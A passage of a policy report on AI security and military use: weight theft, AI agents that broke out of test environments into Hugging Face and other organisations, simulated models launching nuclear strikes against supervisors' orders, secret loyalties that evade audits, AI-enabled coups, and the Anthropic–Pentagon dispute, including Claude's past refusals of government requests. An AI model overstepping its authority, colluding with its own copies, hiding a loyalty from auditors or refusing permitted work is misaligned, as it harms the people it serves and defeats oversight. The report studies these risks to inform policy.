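The 2024 report identified 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report also found that companies might be unable to stop a determined state without government help, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025).

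Two years later, the leading laboratories seem to have reached about SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts them at about that level, which it notes isn't meant to stop attackers with a state's resources. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most were between SL2 and SL3 and that a few had begun work on SL4. Both are outsiders' estimates, since companies don't publish the details needed to confirm them. By both accounts, a foreign intelligence service that made these weights a priority would have a fair chance of getting them.

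SL5 is still mostly a plan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls short of it, and that laboratories will probably not reach it before AI can automate much of AI research. The task force wants American laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. In May 2026 its leaders, with others, published a first version of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

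An attacker can sometimes use a model without stealing it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a report that outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted hacking-capable model, through a contractor in April 2026. The company can end this kind of access by closing the account once it notices, but it cannot recall a stolen copy.

A military customer depends on its supplier's security even when its own is excellent. The Pentagon's copy of a model sits in a cloud accredited for secret material, but the company that trained the model presumably keeps a copy too, and a thief would target whichever is easier to reach. Hiring another supplier gives the military a partly independent check on errors, but it also gives the military's enemies another company to rob or infiltrate.

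### Agents that exceeded their authority

A model can also cause harm without an enemy's involvement if it goes beyond what its users allowed. The largest known case occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. OpenAI believed the agents were isolated, but between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

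*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the testing organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment*, described renewed calls for regulation and for other ways of testing such models. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

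Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had incidents of this kind, in which Claude models broke into real organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly. In another case that year, an AI agent gained access to an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Access does not mean that the agent read or copied patients' records, but the portal was a government system unrelated to the agent's task.

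Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that in September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests caught the problem before customers had the model. But OpenAI ran the tests and made the decision itself, while the Pentagon was moving classified work from Claude to other models, including OpenAI's.

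None of these cases involved a military system, and there seems to be no public report of a language model in Maven acting outside its permissions. The hacking tests also gave agents tools and a reason to break into systems. A model that can only summarise reports and draft orders cannot send those orders. The incidents are therefore poor evidence about a chatbot an analyst uses, but better evidence about the agents militaries also want, which can open files, run programs and send messages.

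The Hugging Face case is worrying for such agents partly because hundreds of copies of a model joined in the same forbidden act, which casts doubt on using one copy to guard another. The copies could also talk to each other, so the misconduct probably spread from copy to copy as well as arising from tendencies they shared. A network with no link to the internet would have kept them away from Hugging Face but not out of other systems on the same network, and a combined platform for intelligence and command connects a great many systems.

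The agents' apparent motive is only slightly reassuring. They don't seem to have wanted to harm anyone, but they ignored a limit that kept them from a better result. An agent with access to intelligence might similarly open a file that its user isn't cleared to see because it contains the answer. An agent that can issue orders, told to get a company across a river by dawn but short of fuel, might file a request in another unit's name. The request would look normal and the fuel would arrive, and the other unit would discover the problem when it ran out of fuel itself.

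Simulations have produced more drastic examples. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study of 12 models, including Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, in which some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not prevent it. No state is known to have given a language model the means to do this. The models were also older than those now in use, and a fictional crisis may encourage dramatic choices. Even so, in a real headquarters, telling a model not to do something is a weaker safeguard than leaving it without the means. OpenAI's agents, after all, escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be sealed, and the company needed a week to work out that they had done it.

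## Seizure and abuse of power by those in control

OpenAI's agents caused harm by ignoring the limits their users had set. A model that follows every instruction can also be dangerous if the person instructing it wants to stay in office illegally or use the state's forces against political rivals.

### The check of human refusal

A ruler who breaks the law needs soldiers to deploy, officials to sign orders, and analysts to find the people the ruler is looking for. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that even dictators rely on people who can abandon them.

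In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough lawmakers got into the chamber to vote the decree down within hours. Hong Jang-won, then a deputy head of the intelligence service, later testified that the chief of military counterintelligence had asked him to trace politicians for arrest, and that he had not done so. Yoon denied ordering any arrests. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, and partly credited the vote to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

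Refusal often fails. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and the army went in without him. One person can rarely stop a plan by refusing, but one person can expose a secret plan by talking. If a plan needs n people and each has an independent chance q of giving it away, the chance that somebody does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

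If each person independently has a 2% chance of leaking a plan (q = 2%), a plan that needs 200 people has a 98% chance of leaking, and a plan that needs ten has an 18% chance. Real conspirators don't act independently, because they frighten and watch one another, but the number of people involved still matters a great deal.

AI that does these people's work makes n smaller. A thousand copies of one model also don't make a thousand independent decisions about whether to obey, because they will tend to all comply or all refuse. (This could help if the model is designed to refuse unlawful orders, which the section on contracts and technical safeguards discusses.) Replacing people can matter well before AI replaces any infantry. Language models already do some of the translating of intercepts and compiling of lists, and the people who used to do all of that work would notice early if their service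 started watching the opposition.

### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest account of where this could lead. It argues that AI more capable than people could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy, and it identifies three risk factors.

One risk is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. Suppose a government replaces many of its soldiers and officials with AI systems instructed to put the president's wishes first. Even if anyone can read those instructions, the danger is that no one who could refuse an order remains in the chain of command.

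A model could also have a hidden loyalty, meaning that it secretly serves a particular person or group against its legitimate users. Davidson and colleagues imagine military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup for whoever built in the loyalty.

The remaining factor is exclusive access. If only a few people can use AI that is far better than any human at strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design, they don't need a disloyal model to seize power. An obedient one is enough, because nobody else has anything comparable to defend themselves with. Anthropic and OpenAI already create a mild version of this exclusivity by reserving their models' full hacking abilities for selected partners, though those partners are numerous and the abilities fall well short of those described above.

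All this concerns future systems. Maven cannot replace an army, and no current model is known to be able to plan and carry out a coup.

### What research says about hidden loyalties

Researchers usually call these "secret loyalties". *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* applies the term only when somebody caused the loyalty on purpose and the model's users, operators and auditors haven't been told. This definition excludes the best-known public example, from July 2025, when users found that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's views before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI said that this was unintended and came from the model's information about its own origins. Users could detect the behaviour because Grok displayed its searches, and it would have been harder to detect in a model that favoured its owner without displaying anything.

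Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted secret loyalties in small open models and found that testing from outside mostly missed them, while checks of the training data found them. But *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, from Forethought, a research group that studies these risks, says that outside audits could probably catch a secret loyalty today, though this may change as models get better at hiding things.

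The two claims may be about different kinds of loyalty. A loyalty that operates only in rare circumstances is hard to detect by testing, but it also does little for its beneficiary the rest of the time. One that affects everything a model does would be far more useful to a plotter and should leave more traces. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* emphasises the gap between a model that subtly favours someone, which experiments have produced, and a model that plans strategically on that person's behalf, which they haven't. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, likewise judge that current models lack the awareness and intelligence to scheme for a hidden master, but they expect that this could change soon. They consider outside testing alone inadequate for national security.

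*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) gives one reason for optimism: a hidden loyalty has to serve somebody in particular. If testers can guess the likely beneficiaries, they can check whether the model treats those people differently from comparable others. But the company holds the training data, so if the suspects are its own leaders, a thorough investigation depends on their cooperation.

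### What each abuser would need

A head of government is best placed to seize power this way, because he already commands the armed forces and appoints many of the people who run their systems. He would need control over the instructions that military AI follows and over who may use it, and a single office could hold both powers. AI would also have to be doing enough of the work that reluctant staff couldn't stall it. The model would have to do things it normally refuses to do, which may require the supplier to retrain it. Armed units would have to act on its output and keep obeying after judges and legislators objected. The supplier's engineers could refuse to retrain the model, the contractor that runs the platform could refuse to install it, and officers could keep their troops in barracks.

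The supplier may be the weakest of these obstacles. *Conflict of Interest*, by Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, lists ways the American executive branch can put pressure on an AI company. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier laboratories worth up to $200 million each, and other departments control export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. The paper compares this with the Biden administration's pressure on social media platforms over posts it considered misinformation. An appeals court called that pressure unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and did not decide whether the conduct was lawful. *Conflict of Interest* adds that a company could guess what the government wants and supply it without being asked. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 is evidence that companies do not always give in, although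 its competitors took over the work.

A company's leaders, by contrast, control the training and the weights but have no troops and no right to give orders to anybody else's. To seize power, they would have to plant a hidden loyalty in a model, or keep a much stronger model for themselves, without their own engineers exposing them. A secretly loyal model would have to pass the customer's tests and be deployed somewhere that gives it real power. If it were a fixed copy that the supplier can't reach after delivery, such as Claude Gov, it would also have to judge for itself when to act, which Banerjee and Aarne think current models can't do. Engineers, security staff, the board, the customer's testers and rival companies could all intervene before the model acted, and the government would still have an army if it did act.

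Inside the company, though, executives face weaker checks than anybody else. Banerjee and Aarne note that executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as ordinary business, and influence the reviews meant to catch them. They mention Volkswagen as one precedent, which for years sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution properly only while the test lasted. The fraud came out after outside researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road. The case shows that people in a large company can hide a product's behaviour from a regulator for years, although it did not involve an attempt to take over a country.

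An insider could be an engineer at the supplier or an official with wide access to the government's copy. The engineer would have to change a model without colleagues noticing, and the change would have to survive later training, testing and the choice of which version to deploy. Reviewers, security staff and the customer's testers would each have a chance to stop it. Banerjee and Aarne rate such attacks as moderately likely, and note that junior staff who work directly on training attract less attention than an executive would. In May 2025, xAI said that somebody had bypassed its review process and changed the public Grok chatbot's instructions to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. The public noticed almost at once because Grok began raising the topic in unrelated conversations. Changing written instructions is also far easier than planting a behaviour in a model's weights.

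Even a successful insider would have no organisation for running a country, so one who wanted more than sabotage would probably be working for somebody who has one, such as a foreign state. Petty abuse is much more likely. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told the Senate of twelve confirmed cases in the previous decade of staff deliberately misusing the agency's surveillance, several of them to spy on partners or former partners. A system that can assemble a profile for a few dollars makes such abuse easier, and its logs help only if somebody other than the abuser reads them.

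### What surveillance adds to command

A ruler with loyal forces but poor information can't identify his opponents until they resist, and even with good information he can't act against them without reliable forces. An AI system that both gathers intelligence and supports military command could give him the information and the forces, letting him deal with resistance before it starts.

In a hypothetical army of 5,000 officers, 10% would refuse an order to break up a parliament. A model reads the officers' messages (the section on intelligence collection explains how) and tries to identify those 500. It correctly flags 400 of them (80%) and wrongly flags 450 of the other 4,500 (10%), for a total of 850 names.

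No fair court could convict anyone on such a list, but the ruler can still post all 850 officers to distant bases or desk jobs. Of the 4,150 who remain, only 100, or 2.4%, would refuse. The chance that a unit with 20 randomly chosen officers contains no refuser rises from 12% to 61%. The false alarms that make mass surveillance so poor at finding terrorists matter much less here, partly because refusers are far more common than terrorists and partly because almost all the harm from a mistake falls on people other than the ruler.

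The example overstates how well the model could predict who would refuse an order. Many people don't know what they would do until the order comes, and officers who know they are being watched will write less. Hundreds of unusual transfers of officers would also attract attention. But the ruler may not need to remove everyone who would refuse. People are more willing to refuse when they expect others to refuse too, and removing the likely organisers makes everyone else less confident that others will.

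According to Hong, military counterintelligence had to ask another service to trace the politicians in Seoul, which gave that service a chance to do nothing. On a shared platform, an official with enough access might not have to ask anyone. The platform would also record his actions, and that record could deter him or later be used to convict him, depending on who controls it.

### How well the argument stands up

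Most weapons still need people to fuel, load or drive them, and a language model that drafts an order can't make a crew obey it. This is the best reason to think that a coup carried out mainly by AI isn't possible now. The reason will weaken as militaries automate, which they have ordinary motives to do, such as saving soldiers' lives and keeping up with an enemy's drones. A plotter also wouldn't have to automate everything, because a few loyal units might be enough to take the capital if the rest of the army didn't intervene. Governing afterwards would take far more people, from tax officials to power-station engineers, and they could still go on strike.

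Access to a model doesn't confer legal authority either, so an officer who receives a strange order from a chief executive can ignore it. This objection is much weaker against the government scenario than the company scenario, where it is strong, because a president already has authority and can keep using it beyond its legal limits. Many officers would then obey because the order came through the usual channel and looked normal.

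Rival models give some protection against one group having exclusive access to frontier AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse want access to stay spread among many parties, within and between countries. A parliament, newspaper or opposition party with a good model of its own is harder to outwit. It's less clear how much rival models help once force is involved, because one office may set the rules for every model the military uses.

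No AI-enabled coup has happened, and nobody has publicly documented a deliberate hidden loyalty in a deployed frontier model. We can infer little about the future from this, since the argument is about abilities that models don't yet have. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* says planted loyalties become potentially catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research. But without past cases, nobody can sensibly estimate the probability of these risks, which is a reason to give more weight to past abuses by rulers and officials with ordinary tools than to hypothetical ones involving robots.

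The plotter also has to trust the AI. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for the system to take power for itself, because the plotter must rely on it and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it makes the danger worse for everyone else, because a reckless plotter could remove the people who might have contained the system and then lose control of it.

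On balance, abuse by a head of government seems a more immediate danger than abuse by a company's leaders. A head of government needs AI only to replace some of the people who might refuse orders, while a company's leaders would also need it to supply armed force and make people obey.

### Moving control from the company to the state

Someone who fears the company more than the state will want the state to hold the weights and run the model itself, or even to nationalise the supplier, which the next section discusses. This moves power from unelected executives to officials who answer to voters and courts, but who also control the army and the police and can arrest people. The isolated copy of Claude is a small example of this transfer, because Anthropic can neither switch it off nor monitor it.

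The executive branch and AI companies also have different reasons to look for abuse. Dillingham and colleagues argue that the executive branch has every incentive to catch a model that favours its developer, but none to catch one that favours the executive branch. The American bodies now in a position to run such tests, including the NSA and a centre in the Commerce Department, are all part of the executive branch. Dillingham and colleagues propose a technical team under Congress instead. A company would gladly expose a rival's biased model, but might keep quiet if its own biggest customer asked it for one.

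If the company trains the model, the state runs it and a third party inspects it, more people are in a position to object. The company also keeps its ability to withhold the next model in a crisis, which many officials want to eliminate. Dividing control this way fails if the company and the government want the same thing.

Hastings-Woodhouse considers the extreme case, a single American government project to build AI that equals people at all mental work. She takes no position on whether it should exist, but warns that a careless project could damage national security more than leaving things as they are. Her design includes a board empowered by Congress to block major decisions, a channel for staff to object anonymously through a surrogate, and plans for responding to a power grab from inside the project. She designed the dissent channel for warnings about safety. It could presumably also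 carry warnings about the project's leaders, but it would be of little use if those leaders could dismiss the board.

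## How the supplier's own government reacts

A government that dislikes a supplier's limits has several options short of taking over the company. The table lists them from mildest to most forceful. The American government used or threatened the first four in its dealings with Anthropic.

| Option | How it works | Main cost to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Buy access | Sign a contract on the supplier's terms | The supplier keeps its limits |
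| Demand wider terms | Make contracts depend on dropping the limits | The supplier may refuse and take a good model with it |
| Compel supply | Order the company by law to do the work | Lawsuits and an unwilling supplier |
| Exclude the company | Bar its products from government systems and contractors' government work | Loss of the product, and nervous suppliers |
| Build a replacement | Train a model that the state owns | Years of work, scarce staff and vast computing power |
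| Take ownership | Buy or seize all or part of the company | Compensation, departing staff and more power in few hands |

### Buying access and demanding wider terms

In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, far less than it would cost to develop a comparable model. Anthropic can charge this little because it spreads development costs over all its customers. But the low price also limits the Pentagon's influence, because Anthropic could afford to lose a contract worth at most $100 million a year on average.

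In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the portal for unclassified work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without human involvement. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so any exception for Anthropic would have breached a general policy.

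Anthropic's Amodei and the Pentagon's Michael exchanged draft clauses by email for three months, and the emails stayed polite. Amodei also published a long essay about "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and newspapers cited unnamed sources in reports on the talks. The Pentagon also learned that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says that press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January. The record doesn't show whether the executive doubted that the operation was lawful or that Claude could do the job. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael later cited the executive's question as a reason for distrust.

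Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

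### Whether the government could compel supply

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other customers' orders. Most of its use is routine, and the Pentagon attaches a priority rating to about 300,000 orders a year. More unusually, President Trump used it in 2020 to order General Motors to make ventilators, and President Biden used its information-gathering powers in 2023 to make AI developers report on their largest training runs. Trump cancelled Biden's order in January 2025.

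Forcing Anthropic to drop its two limits would have been a new use of the Act. The government's case would probably have been strongest for the copies of Claude it already had. Only a contract enforced those limits, so removing them would have required no engineering. Anthropic could have replied that the Act lets the government get a product ahead of other customers but not rewrite the terms of sale. The regulations allow a supplier to reject a priority order from a customer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". No court seems to have decided whether limits negotiated for one customer count as regular terms.

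An order to train a new model that refuses less would have been harder to enforce. Training involves thousands of small decisions, so if the model turned out poorly, an inspector would struggle to tell whether the company had resisted the order or run into ordinary difficulties. It would also have given a resentful company control over training military models, which is close to the danger Michael's memo later cited as a reason to exclude Anthropic.

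According to the law firm Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), some senators called the government's stance "incoherent and extreme" because it treated Anthropic as a threat while threatening to force it to supply its technology. The California court made much the same point. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a government can badly need a product from a company it distrusts. But if Hegseth really feared sabotage, forcing Anthropic to keep supplying its technology would have been reckless.

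### Exclusion under two laws

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the phase-out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon, whose cloud runs Claude, from doing business with Anthropic.

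The paperwork came afterwards, with Michael finishing a four-page memo on the risk on 2 March and Hegseth signing the formal determinations the next day. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive one of the determinations until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

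Hegseth had relied on two laws. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company can challenge an exclusion under the 2018 Act by petitioning the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days. Anthropic did so on 9 March, and on the same day it challenged the designation under the other law in a federal district court in California.

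| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
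| Outcome in 2026 | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September |

Government lawyers soon retreated from Hegseth's wider ban. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the California court that the § 3252 designation did not stop military contractors from using Claude in work for other customers, or even from using it under a general licence to write software for a military system.

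### Retaliation or a contract dispute

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction suspending Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation. The injunction left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. It did not affect the designation under the 2018 Act, which the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend on 8 April. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. The Pentagon therefore went on removing Claude (see the section on dependence).

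In her final ruling in August, Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system. She also found that officials had skipped required steps, which the government admitted, and had penalised the company without first letting it respond. Most importantly, she found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech.

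Lin asked what would have happened if Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms without saying anything publicly. Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action, the government has to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. Lin thought it had failed to do so. Michael's memo said that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years, and the Pentagon had cleared the company for top-secret work in that time. Government lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of its contract. If so, accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have removed the supposed risk.

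The two years of good relations are weaker evidence than they look, because the Pentagon's demand to use the model for all lawful purposes was new. A limit that caused no trouble in 2024 could become unacceptable once the Pentagon wanted to do more with the model.

Lin also stressed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic at most $100 million a year, while the company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions". Anthropic made that estimate as a litigant, and it has since fared better than the estimate suggested. Harris and Cho mention a surge in public use of Claude in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, and the company went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. But the injunction had blocked the broadest measures within a month, so Anthropic's success doesn't prove that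 they would have been harmless.

### The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate"

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's 25 September opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Anthropic had argued that "otherwise manipulate", coming after words such as "sabotage", must mean hostile or underhand interference. Katsas disagreed. He considered manipulation a "certainty" as well as a risk, because Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain uses, which changes how the product works. According to RedState, he had "no reason to doubt" that the company acted with "noble intentions", but its motives were irrelevant under this law.

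Each side has support in the text. Few people would say that a carmaker manipulates a car by fitting a speed limiter, so Anthropic's reading seems closer to ordinary English. However, Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item on the list. It also wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", a difference the D.C. Circuit relied on to explain why its ruling was compatible with the one in California.

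Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant subversive or deceptive interference, not a company openly enforcing known limits on its own product. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) agrees with RedState on this, but also reproduces a passage wrongly naming her as the author of the majority opinion. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she argued that Anthropic *did* fall within the definition. That would have put her in the majority on the main question, so the summary probably omits a "not" by mistake.

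Katsas and Rao also relied on Claude's past refusals of government requests, which according to PJ Media involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that Anthropic had since fixed these problems. The court excused the lack of advance notice because the matter was urgent, as the war with Iran began within days of the break. It agreed that free-speech law protected Anthropic's public statements but found that they had not caused the designation. In its view, Hegseth acted because the negotiations had failed.

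Two courts considered the same dispute and disagreed about the government's motive. The failed negotiations explain why the Pentagon wanted Claude out of its own systems, but they don't explain well Trump's order to civilian agencies or Hegseth's ban on unrelated business with Anthropic. The California case mainly concerned those two measures.

### What the ruling means for other contractors

The immediate effect is on companies that use Claude in military work. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, those whose contracts contain the clauses that implement the 2018 Act may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products, report that use, and stop it if the Pentagon tells them to. It is less clear what a firm must do if it makes radar parts but uses Claude only for its payroll.

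The reasoning could also apply to other AI companies. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so on Katsas's reading they all manipulate their products. The secretary is then left to decide which of them the Pentagon excludes. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a cloud provider would become a supply-chain risk by warning that it will cut off a government that doesn't pay its bills, and whether a logistics contractor would become one by refusing to send staff into a war zone without protection. The cloud example is more realistic, because the Act concerns information technology and related goods.

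CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, and the company can sell to everyone else. But the D.C. Circuit quickly dismissed Anthropic's argument that milder measures were available, so this requirement may not restrain a determined secretary much.

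### Who should decide

Katsas warned that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation and that an unconstrained one might invent targets. He concluded that the president and the secretary have to balance these risks. His argument is strong because it holds even if Anthropic is right about Claude's faults. Somebody has to weigh a possible mistake by the model against a possible refusal, and the company knows little about how much harm a refusal would do in a particular battle. Thayer adds that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage.

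Michael repeated the charge on television on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company bars its software from "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. This doesn't match the court record, in which Anthropic's military terms contained only two prohibitions. RedState also lists weapons development among the uses the company allowed. Michael may have been thinking of Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms.

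Anthropic's supporters can accept that elected officials decide how to fight, but they object that the Pentagon could have protected that authority by buying from another supplier. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of "hostility or bad motive".

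A week later, 17 former national-security officials backed the request. They noted that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he signed the determination, and wrote that "conclusion first and justification later is the hallmark of pretext". They had served under both parties, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, though the best-known signatories, such as Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, worked for Democratic presidents. Criticism has also come from the right. In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) objected to flimsy allegations of security threats and to officials attacking companies on social media.

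The former officials also argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes might lead to a designation. Companies will probably keep the safeguards their other customers want, but they may become less candid. If a company's tests showed that its model was bad at telling soldiers from farmers, the company would have less reason to write a limit on targeting into a contract, and the military might discover the fault only when using the model.

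In November, a think tank allied with Trump filed a brief opposing a rehearing, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier models (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The government told the court on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. Rehearing requests rarely succeed, but Morse thinks this one probably will, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision when he published his article on 20 November.

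### Building a replacement

After excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon turned to the company's competitors. By 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. This made the Pentagon less dependent on any one company, but it would need a model of its own to stop depending on commercial suppliers.

Training a frontier model would strain even the American government. El Capitan, the Energy Department's fastest supercomputer in 2025, had about 44,000 processors suited to AI, while xAI's largest site that year had about 200,000. Ordinary civil-service pay is capped at around $200,000 a year, while leading AI researchers can earn millions. The government could avoid the pay cap by having a contractor run the project, as it does at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, but the contractor would be another supplier,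 albeit one working with government property.

Starting from a model whose weights anybody can download would save most of the training cost, but the result would probably lag behind the most advanced models, as China's Kimi K3 did. A military would also worry about hidden faults in a model trained by a rival country.

Even a weaker state-owned model might translate intercepts and summarise reports well enough to keep a headquarters working if a supplier withdrew. It would also strengthen the government's position in negotiations, because the government would have less to fear from a refusal. The government would have to keep the model up to date and let staff practise with it, but funding for a system that hardly anyone uses in normal times is easy to cut.

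### Public ownership and a single national project

States sometimes buy important suppliers. In 2021, Britain's defence ministry bought Sheffield Forgemasters, which makes steel parts for nuclear submarines, for £2.56 million. A frontier AI laboratory would cost far more. Anthropic is valued at almost $2 trillion, roughly two years of American defence spending, and the US Constitution would require the government to pay fair compensation even if it seized the company instead of buying it.

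The president would probably also need Congress to authorize a takeover. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in the First World War under an act of Congress. The government paid the owners and returned the lines in 1920. An AI company would be harder to take over than a railway, because the researchers who know how to train the next model could resign even if the government seized the weights and computers.

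A government can also take partial ownership of a supplier. In 2025 the American government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel and obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto certain decisions without owning the company. For very little money, a golden share in an AI laboratory might let officials block a sale abroad or a sudden withdrawal of service. It would also give the executive branch a permanent way to pressure the company out of public view.

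Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for going further in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to surpass humans within years and predicted that the American government would start some form of national AI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that a start-up can't protect such a system from foreign spies, and that no private chief executive should command something so powerful. He also argued that the government has a chain of command, courts and long experience with secrets, and that a project with a secure lead could slow down for safety. He thought the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with companies such as Lockheed Martin, and did not expect literal nationalisation.

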